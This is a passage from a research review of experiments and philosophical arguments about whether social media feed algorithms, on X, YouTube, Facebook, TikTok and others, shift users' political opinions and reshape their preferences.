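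The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the finding about attitudes. It still narrows the scope of the attitude finding, because for part of the study the researchers were comparing a chronological feed with an unusually restrained version of the ranked feed.

A more important limitation for the idea of a prior breach is that the participants had been using ranked feeds before the experiment, so the researchers could measure only what happened when ranking stopped. If ranking had already changed people's opinions, and those opinions had settled, removing it might have had no effect.

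### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Experiments on YouTube's recommendations avoid this limitation by adding influence instead of removing it. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a copy of the site with real videos and recommendations about gun control and the minimum wage. Participants answered a survey and came back a week later to watch an opening video. They then chose each further video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. A "slanted" version of the algorithm mostly offered videos from the same side as the last one, while a "balanced" version offered both sides equally.

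Across three experiments with 7,851 people, slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but barely changed their views on policy. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) later reached the same conclusion from four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

People watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, where some of the researchers work. The 2023 paper states that years of use, or use by especially susceptible people, could have a larger effect. The experiments make it unlikely that a single evening of one-sided recommendations changes most people's politics much, but they were too short to test for a slow drift. In the tilt model, even seven weeks produced only a small part of the eventual shift.

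Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied YouTube's recommendations using automated accounts that started with real people's browsing histories. According to Liu and colleagues, the study found that YouTube quickly "forgets" that a user watched extremist videos if the account switches to moderate ones. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Elizabeth Nolan Brown, 2024) reports that Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, said someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically do on YouTube. Automated accounts have no opinions to change, so the study can't show how recommendations affect people. It does suggest that YouTube's record of a person's past may have little lasting effect on what it recommends, an important difference from X.

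### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between "For you", a feed that an algorithm selects and orders, and "Following", which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. Because some people already used "Following", the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

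The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed them again. The main results cover the 4,965 people who completed both surveys. About 85% of them said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

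Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed held more conservative views afterward than those who did not. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. The change appeared in people's policy priorities (0.11), in their view that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable (0.08) and in pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine (0.12). Those who switched also used X more.

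Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The index moved by only 0.017 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from the University of St. Gallen, one of the researchers' universities, suggests that views on current issues may shift quickly while political identities take much longer to change.

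The averages for the four groups show the pattern more plainly:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
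| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The three groups that had used the algorithm in 2023 look similar, while the group that had stayed off it differs. This pattern would be expected if the algorithm changes people's views fairly quickly and the changes last. But people were randomly assigned only between the first two columns and, separately, between the last two. Those in the first two columns had chosen a different feed from the others before the experiment began, and might have held different views anyway.

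Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, to find out what the algorithm was promoting. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

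The amount of conservative content doesn't seem to explain who changed their mind. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, yet their views hardly changed. The share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, whose views did change. They may have been more willing to believe what they saw, or it may have mattered more that activists had replaced journalists. The sample was too small to test such differences between groups reliably.

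To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues start with the accounts people follow. Switching the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, but switching it off did not reduce the number of people following them. Someone who follows an activist because the algorithm recommended him will still see his posts in the chronological feed. To measure this effect, the researchers compared what people would have seen in their chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, a 60% increase, for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points) because few participants ran the extension at the end.

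The evidence that the algorithm's effects persist comes from two different groups. One group switched the algorithm on and followed more conservative accounts. The other group, which had used the algorithm before the experiment, switched it off and did not unfollow such accounts. Nobody in the experiment switched it on and then off again, so the claim that its effects persist assumes that the first group would also have kept the accounts after switching it off.

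### What a null on switching off can show

Switching the algorithm off would change nothing if it had never influenced its regular users, or if it had influenced them permanently. A null result can't separate these possibilities, although the first would mean there had been no breach and the second would be fairly strong evidence of one. This is also true of the Facebook and Instagram experiments. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting exposure to followed accounts may explain the null result there, but nobody switched Meta's algorithms on for people who had been using the platforms without them.

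Chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry on X. The published estimate for switching off implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. An effect equal and opposite to that of switching on would have been −0.12, well outside that interval.

Slow recovery doesn't explain the asymmetry either, at least if opinions behave like interests in the tilt model. In that model, a tilted feed gives the same push every week, whatever the person already thinks. With the earlier figures, seven weeks of that push separate two otherwise identical groups by 2.6 points, whether both began without the tilt or both had lived with it for years. Under the model, switching the algorithm on and switching it off should therefore have equally large effects. A large effect from switching it on and none from switching it off would require either different kinds of people in the two halves of the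 experiment or something that keeps acting after the algorithm is gone.

The list of followed accounts could be that something. Let $c$ be the tilt of the algorithmic feed and $c'$ the tilt that remains in the chronological feed because of accounts that a person picked up from the algorithm. In the simplest version of the model, the effects over the same period are

$$\text{switching on} \propto c, \qquad \text{switching off} \propto -(c - c')$$

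If $c'$ is nearly as large as $c$, switching off the recommender removes almost none of the feed's influence on a person's views, so they stay where they are. They might drift back within months if somebody cleared the list.

The published figures suggest that followed accounts are only part of the explanation. After seven weeks, 11.7% of users with the algorithm followed any conservative account, compared with 8% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. If the extra 3.7% of users accounted for the whole average shift of 0.12 standard deviations, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations, which isn't believable. Even if the shift came from all 11.7%, each would have had to move by about one standard deviation, a very large change for seven weeks. The researchers had data on accounts for only about half the sample, and their software may have missed some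 conservative accounts. Still, much of the shift probably came from people reading posts that the algorithm showed them, and the accounts they followed would not keep supplying those posts.

Another possibility is that the opinions themselves lasted. Someone who came to distrust the Trump investigations in August may have gone on distrusting them because she found the arguments convincing or because nothing prompted her to reconsider. This would be a lasting change in the person rather than in her surroundings, but it may be a change in what she believes more than in what she wants. The war in Ukraine and the investigations were also fairly recent news, so the experiment can't show that opinions formed while using a feed last for many years.

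The explanation Gauthier and colleagues can least rule out is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Users had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did were slightly older on average, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry. But people who reject the default may also differ in ways the survey did not capture, such as a desire for control, and may react differently to the same posts. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), though she considers the study rigorous. If the algorithm's regular users were people it doesn't affect, switching it off would not change their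 opinions.

I think the evidence that switching the algorithm on shifts opinion is solid for the people and period studied, but the evidence that the shift persists is much weaker. A better test of persistence would start with people on the chronological feed, switch the algorithm on for all of them, and later switch it off for a random half. Restoring the original list of followed accounts for some of that half would show whether the new opinion lasts by itself or is sustained by accounts people followed while the algorithm was on.

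A lasting change to a user's feed would matter in practice even if her preferences stayed the same. After turning the algorithm off, she may believe she has gone back to a feed she chose herself, although the algorithm suggested some of the accounts in it. But if she still follows an activist it suggested, that doesn't prove a lasting preference, because she may value his posts or may never have got round to unfollowing him.

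Whether the algorithm steered opinion is a separate question. It favoured posts that attract engagement, and in 2023 those posts leaned conservative. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of the competition for attention, and that the same design could push opinion in another direction in another country. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, although an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. In either case, what the system showed people followed from someone's objective, but nobody has shown that the resulting opinions served that objective, for instance because people with more conservative views then spent more time on X.

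### Removing hostile posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only how often people saw one kind of political post on X. They used a language model to score political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and selected those with at least four. These made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

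The experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, took place in the summer of 2024 and involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. For the first three days, a browser extension made no changes to their feeds. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' "For you" feeds and added more hostile posts to others'. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder.

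So removing something from the feed can change how people feel within a week, even after years of seeing it. This counts against the idea that any change a feed makes in someone's political feelings is permanent. It also fits the explanation based on followed accounts. Switching to a chronological feed leaves in place hostile posts from accounts the user follows, but Piccardi's extension pushed such posts down no matter who wrote them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the index that changed in Gauthier's experiment covered policy and news, while Piccardi's experiment measured feelings towards a party.

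The two effects were almost equal in size, even though one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23% more. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, removing posts should have had a much larger effect than adding them. The added posts may have been more powerful, since the extension chose ones that matched the user's own side and could take them from other participants' feeds. The estimates are also imprecise (the confidence interval for removing posts is 0.2 to 4.1 degrees), so the true effects might differ considerably.

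People reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through a feed with fewer hostile posts, but their emotions afterwards did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. Their warmth towards the other party still differed in a survey the day after the experiment ended. Nobody checked whether this difference lasted for a month.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, has since tested whether such effects extend to other platforms and longer periods. It ran for six months around the 2024 US election and assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. One ranking promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027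 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side.

This effect is too small to be a dramatic change in anyone, and it did not extend to people's empathy for the other side or their support for political violence. Stray and colleagues note that their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking could have a larger effect. Still, six months of changed feeds did not move people further than seven days had in Piccardi's experiment. The interventions were different, so this isn't a clean test of whether effects build up over time, but it doesn't support the runaway process in some of the simulations, where each cycle of the feedback loop moves people further.

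The results for time spent are also relevant to steering, because if platforms profit from making users hostile, feeds that reduce hostility should also reduce time spent. The alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent or engagement. At least on X, making users dislike the other party would apparently have done little to help a system designed only to keep people on the site. X's ranking may still increase that dislike as a side effect of promoting posts that get a reaction.

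Neither experiment repeats the most important part of Gauthier's, because no participant switched from no algorithm to an ordinary commercial one. Gauthier and colleagues call for experiments that switch an algorithm on at other platforms.

### Leaving the platform

Some researchers have paid people to stop using social media altogether. This removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, so it might reveal influence that persists in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such experiments on Facebook. In 2018, people who deactivated their accounts became less politically polarised. Before the 2020 election, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

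These results fit the idea that followed accounts sustain political attitudes, which is how Gauthier and colleagues read them, but they support it only weakly. The 2018 index of polarisation included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook would change the answer even if people's attitudes stayed the same. Feelings towards the parties did not change significantly. Deactivation also removes friends' posts, groups and advertisements, and frees the time people had spent on the site, so any later shift in opinion may have little to do with the recommender.

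*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* (2024) reports another deactivation experiment, in which people who left Facebook also ended up knowing less about politics. Someone who knows less after a few weeks away may answer policy questions differently for that reason alone, and her answers would not show what she would want if she were as well informed as the people who stayed.

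### Effects that individuals' answers can miss

Almost all these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's unchanged. A participant's friends still see what the ordinary algorithm shows them and repeat it to her. Writers and politicians still compose their posts to suit that algorithm. If a recommender shapes opinion partly by rewarding certain kinds of posts, the effect reaches both treated and untreated participants, so comparing them won't reveal it.

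In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed Twitter users individual tweets and asked how each one made them feel about their own political side and the other. Tweets the engagement-based algorithm selected made people feel better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. The researchers say it is unclear whether these reactions last. They also note that Guess and colleagues could not have detected the effects of an algorithm that changes what people choose to write.

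Stray and colleagues expect effects of this kind to make their own rankings more powerful if a platform adopted them for everyone. That is plausible but still only a prediction. The same argument could make almost any null result compatible with a large influence, so it isn't evidence that the influence is large.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) tries to estimate how a chronological feed would affect a whole network. It finds a consistent reduction in how far the debate is split into separate camps, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no significant effect on individuals' affective polarisation. Both results can be true, because a feed can change who hears from whom without making anyone more hostile. A debate can also divide into camps without any change in what each person wants.

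## Whether people still disagree with their feeds

Experiments that take a feed away can't easily separate people it never influenced from people it influenced permanently. Complaints provide another check, one that doesn't require finding people who have never used a recommender. Suppose a woman watches baking videos until one in the morning and is annoyed with herself afterwards. She is judging her evening by some standard, perhaps her plan to be asleep by eleven. If the feed had changed all her wants to suit its objective, she would have wanted to stay up watching and would have no grounds for objecting. Her regret is therefore evidence against a complete reversal.

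It doesn't rule out a partial one. A platform earns money when she watches, whatever she thinks of it the next day, so a system could control her behaviour without changing her judgment. The feed would then determine what she chooses at night but not her meta-preferences (her preferences about her own preferences). Her regret may also be limited to the two hours she lost, and she may never wonder where her liking for baking came from.

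A user whose feed serves her well would say she is happy with it, and so would a user whose wants the feed has thoroughly reshaped, so this answer doesn't help us tell the two cases apart.

She might even have picked up her objection from the feed, which could well show videos about giving up one's phone. But if she acted on it by using the app less, her new desire would not serve a system built to increase use.

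Complaints are more informative when researchers know why people keep doing what they object to. Someone caught in a habit should want the app less after a few weeks away. Someone with weak self-control should welcome a limit she sets in advance, and someone under social pressure should be glad to leave if everybody else left too. A person whose wants had come to match the feed would see no point in setting a limit or in everybody leaving together.

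### Ratings of individual posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter, provides the most direct comparison between what a feed shows and what its users say they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then viewed these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

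Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. One would expect these results if the algorithm had changed people's behaviour but not their judgment, or if it had changed nobody and was relying on a poor measure of what people want.

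Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the algorithm's timeline, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. People's stated preferences therefore aren't obviously more generous than their clicks. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because it affects whom people follow.

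In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why a feed's ranking differs from what its users approve of. In autumn 2024 they compared the personal values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in their feeds. They used a list of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model judged which ones each post expressed. A correlation of 1 would mean that a feed ranked the values exactly as the user did, and −1 that it ranked them in reverse. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

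People's likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, but their replies did not. Democrats' replies even leaned slightly towards posts that went against their values. X's published code has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts like it, as if the objection were a preference. The evidence is thin, coming from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test.

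People asked about their preferences may also give the respectable answer. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 18-to-24-year-olds said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To reduce the temptation to look good, the researchers asked 20 of them to build a feed for an invented person. The participants chose better sources than an engagement-maximising feed did, and considered the result more satisfying. However, nobody had to use these feeds. The researchers had also left out the four people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

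### Habit and self-control

Telling a researcher that a post is unwelcome requires no sacrifice. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether people would give something up to use social media less. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how much time the participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less had made people want them less, though nearly four fifths of the reduction had disappeared by the final three weeks.

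To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily limits on each app. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it on the spot. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature. They would have had no reason to want the feature if the apps had completely reshaped their preferences.

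From both results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes because, in their model, each day's overuse also raises the next day's demand.

The 31% does not measure the share of behaviour that recommenders have captured, because the experiment did not change the recommenders and people can waste an evening in a web browser without one. "Habit" also has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers any case in which using something today raises the demand for it tomorrow, so it applies both to a woman who opens the app without thinking and to one who has learned to love baking videos. The limits people set in advance show how much they want to watch, which is how the 31% is separated from the rest. The other 69% is use that people would have chosen for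 themselves, and it could include many wants that a feed created and its users now endorse.

Participants also differed a great deal. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. These data predate the boom in short videos, so current figures could be quite different.

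Regret about individual sessions follows a similar pattern. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, most of them students, for a week and collected their answers about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as the length of the session did. Once the researchers took that gap into account, length mattered little. Regret was also higher at night and after someone had been using a productivity app. People seem to judge a session against a plan they made before opening the app, although those who felt bad about a session may have remembered a stricter plan than the one they had made.

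Ahmed and colleagues also review earlier studies that connect regret more closely with recommenders. In one, people seldom regretted messaging or posting but often regretted scrolling a feed or following recommendations. In an analysis of more than 34,000 phone screenshots, people drifted from their original purpose in about 60% of sessions, and regret was highest in those sessions. But most of this regret concerns time and attention, and a person can have firm views about how long to scroll even if the feed formed her taste in videos.

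### Apps that people would pay to abolish

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call a product a "product market trap" if its active users would prefer it not to exist. A student might use Instagram for exactly as long as she had planned and still wish that nobody had it.

They tested for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students, using choices with real money at stake. A student said, for example, how much she would need to leave Instagram for four weeks. The researchers could later draw an offer at random and carry it out if her answer implied that she would accept, which gave her a reason to answer honestly. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for current users:

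| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when other students get the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The last row suggests that the students, who seem from the first row to want TikTok badly, want it in large part because they don't want to be the only one missing from it. Among users who wished the platform would disappear from their circle, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. If a feed had given them a strong taste for its videos, they should have wanted the videos whether or not their classmates were watching.

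The value of other social apps also depends on whether other people use them. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued alternatives to TikTok substantially more if a ban would remove everyone from TikTok than if they alone were leaving.

The averages hide a split among users. On TikTok, 60% put a negative value on having the platform on campus, compared with only 46% on Instagram. When asked a different question, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, perhaps because it is easier to wish for four weeks without an app than a lifetime. Students are also more closely tied to one another than most users are, so the results may not generalize. And because the experiment concerned whole platforms, it can't show how much of the pressure comes from recommenders rather than from seeing friends'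 parties, which could create plenty of pressure even in an unranked feed.

### Choosing the feed anyway

The opposing view is that people choose these services and could stop using them. According to Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), most American teenagers still use YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Guess and colleagues found that people given chronological feeds spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. On this view, people complain about their feeds as they complain about their jobs, and their behaviour is a better guide to what they want than their complaints.

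*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) provides some of the best evidence that people still disagree with their feeds. In an experiment involving 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, some users saw randomly chosen posts instead of the usual ranked ones. Exposure to "toxic" posts, meaning posts hostile to minorities, fell by 27%, mainly because the users most interested in such posts spent less time on the app. Those users also engaged more with the toxic posts they did find, and a survey suggested that people were moving to other platforms. By the time of the experiment, these users evidently wanted the toxic posts themselves. If the ranking had merely been pushing the posts at people with no taste for them, those people should have been indifferent or pleased to see fewer. But they had been using the ranked feed until then, so the experiment can't show where their taste for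 toxic posts came from.

Allcott and colleagues likewise don't think the harm from overuse outweighs the benefits of social media. They estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's yearly value range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. But Bursztyn and colleagues point out that standard estimates of value assume everyone else keeps using the platform, and the students' valuations turned negative when everyone else would leave too.

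People who prefer a ranked feed also may not want it ranked by engagement. In an eight-week experiment, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, to one of three rankings (Northwestern University, 2026). A chronological feed and one designed to diversify content both showed people less contentious posts than the engagement-based feed did, while keeping their experience positive.

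Letting users choose their own ranking should be a more direct test. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a small trial in which people could switch between standard personalisation and a more diverse mode. They clicked on 65.4% of the standard recommendations and 62.1% of the diverse ones. This slightly favours the opposing view, but clicks are the measure in dispute. Users also changed their settings 248 times, so they were not simply accepting what the system gave them.

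Few people on the big platforms use such controls, but that is poor evidence that they are happy with the default. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a Georgetown University institute's study drawing on documents from American lawsuits, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature for taking breaks. TikTok's leaders at first required that new screen-time tools cut use by no more than 5%. The adults who kept binding limits in the 2020 experiment had help setting them up. The groups and tools were different, but the contrast between the adults' 78% and the teenagers' 1% suggests that uptake depends heavily on design. GFF (2025), a German civil-rights organisation, joined three other groups in a legal complaint alleging that Meta makes its non-algorithmic feed hard to choose and prevents users from making it the default.

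Users who object to their feeds may have little power to change them. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, audited how much influence people have over TikTok's feed. Users' signals changed the feed only temporarily, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026). A tool built by researchers, described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), gives X users a slider for each basic value, but it only reorders posts that X's algorithm has already selected.

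Offering people control over their feed can also make them more satisfied even when the posts stay the same. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed participants identical posts from an invented platform and offered half the participants a filter against toxic political content. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. Satisfaction of this kind can't show that a feed matches what its users want, let alone that it hasn't changed what they want.

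### What a deepening reversal would look like

Suppose angry political posts make up 30% of what people engage with today, while people say that 10% would be about right. Ten years later the two numbers agree. If both are 10%, feeds have changed to match what people already wanted. If both are 30%, people's judgment may have followed their behaviour, as it would if a partial reversal were becoming complete. The gap closes in both cases, so telling them apart requires the two separate figures.

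The worrying trend is therefore a gap that narrows because stated preferences move towards engagement. A widening gap would also be worrying, because people would be doing more of what they disapprove of, but it would show that they still disapproved. New controls over recommendations could narrow the gap harmlessly. In June 2026 Meta's Threads added one called "Your Algo", and Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes such controls as both a benefit to users and a way for companies to boost engagement.

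Researchers could detect a deepening reversal by showing the same archived posts to comparable groups of users every year and recording separately what people engage with and what they say they want. They would also need to survey people who don't use ranked feeds, in case tastes were changing for other reasons. No published study appears to have done this. The Twitter audit covers about two weeks in 2023. In an earlier version, Milli and colleagues reported finding almost no previous evidence, even from a single moment, on how well ranking algorithms satisfied users' stated preferences. The 2024 study of values on X used different questions, so the two can't be used to track change over time.

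Pew's surveys of American teenagers come closest to showing a trend. The share who said they spent too much time on social media was 36% in 2022, 27% in 2023 and 45% in the most recent survey, according to HispanicAd's *10 facts about teens and social media*, which reproduces Pew's findings. CNN (2025) reports that the most recent survey covered 1,391 teenagers in autumn 2024 and that 44% said they had cut back.

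Those figures give no sign that teenagers are losing the ability to object. But a fall of nine points followed by a rise of eighteen is too erratic to reflect a slow change in what they want, and the question is about how much time they spend, not what they watch. Public argument about phones may account for some of the rise. In the same survey, 48% thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% thought it had a mostly negative effect on them personally.

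Even a careful series could mislead, because people judge posts partly against what they have been seeing. In a follow-up experiment by Alqabandi and colleagues, people who saw only positive posts gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw a mix of positive and negative ones. A platform that removed its worst posts might therefore get more complaints about the rest, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

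## Which preferences should count once they have been shaped

If measurements over many years showed that feeds had changed what people want, that would establish a cause, but not that anything had gone wrong. As Hayek argued in reply to Galbraith, people learn most of their wants from others, so outside influence alone can't discredit a want.

The usual defence of recommenders depends on which preferences count. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes the defence as the claim that these systems estimate people's preferences and recommend items accordingly, and that satisfying preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy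 have since undermined. If they are right, the defence fails even for preferences that no recommender has shaped. Their criticism is limited to the current defence, and they sketch a research programme to give recommenders better foundations.

Shaped preferences add Galbraith's difficulty, since a system that creates a want and then satisfies it would do well on any measure of satisfaction.

### Four tests and one fan

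Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, remark that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a single weekend. They offer no study of this, but it makes a good test case because the change is significant without being sinister. Suppose that on Friday a woman mildly likes a singer. Her feed follows one song with interviews, live recordings and fan videos, and by Sunday night she has watched sixty of them. A year later she travels to concerts, has made friends there, and says she is glad it happened.

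The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. On his account, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. Brown, who applies this idea to recommenders, gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but deep down would rather paint. The fan is better placed than the lawyer, because she loves the singer and is happy that she does. A desire to keep watching until one in the morning would fail the test if the viewer regretted it.

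Frankfurt held that it doesn't matter how a person came by the desires she endorses. A hypnotist could therefore produce a fan who passes Frankfurt's test as easily as this one. Many people find that implication hard to accept, and it is the main reason for wanting a test based on how desires were formed.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines preferences that people have unintentionally adjusted to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called these preferences adaptive. He thought a want could not have arisen in this way if the person was free to act on it and equally free not to. The fan seems to pass this test too, because they could have searched for any other music.

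Elster's idea fits the wants a feed takes away better than the ones it adds. Suppose the woman used to like folk music, her feed stopped offering it, and she now says it was always rather dull. If she liked it again once the feed offered it, that would be one sign of adaptation, because Elster thought adaptive preferences reverse when the options return, while changes learned from experience tend to last.

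Other philosophers have considered the history of desires more generally. Alfred Mele imagined two equally dedicated philosophers. One developed her dedication over the course of her life. The other became the first woman's psychological twin overnight, after a dean had her secretly brainwashed to make her more productive. Both endorse their devotion to work, so only their histories can explain why the second woman's devotion seems less her own. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided nothing impaired her ability to reflect.

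The fan's result on Christman's test depends on what she knows about the process. She may not mind when she sees a list of the sixty videos, but she may feel differently if she learns that the system chose them because people who watch them in that order tend to open the app every day. In practice she can't find out, because the company doesn't publish this information and may not have it.

Nora Ammann, who writes about how AI could change human values, considers a value change illegitimate if people couldn't direct and correct it as it happened, or if something seriously impaired their ability to do so. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she applies this test to platforms with high performative power, the capacity to change their users' behaviour. She judges the changes these platforms cause illegitimate because users take no meaningful part in them,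 and because the ordering of items and the pull of compelling content make it harder for users to change course.

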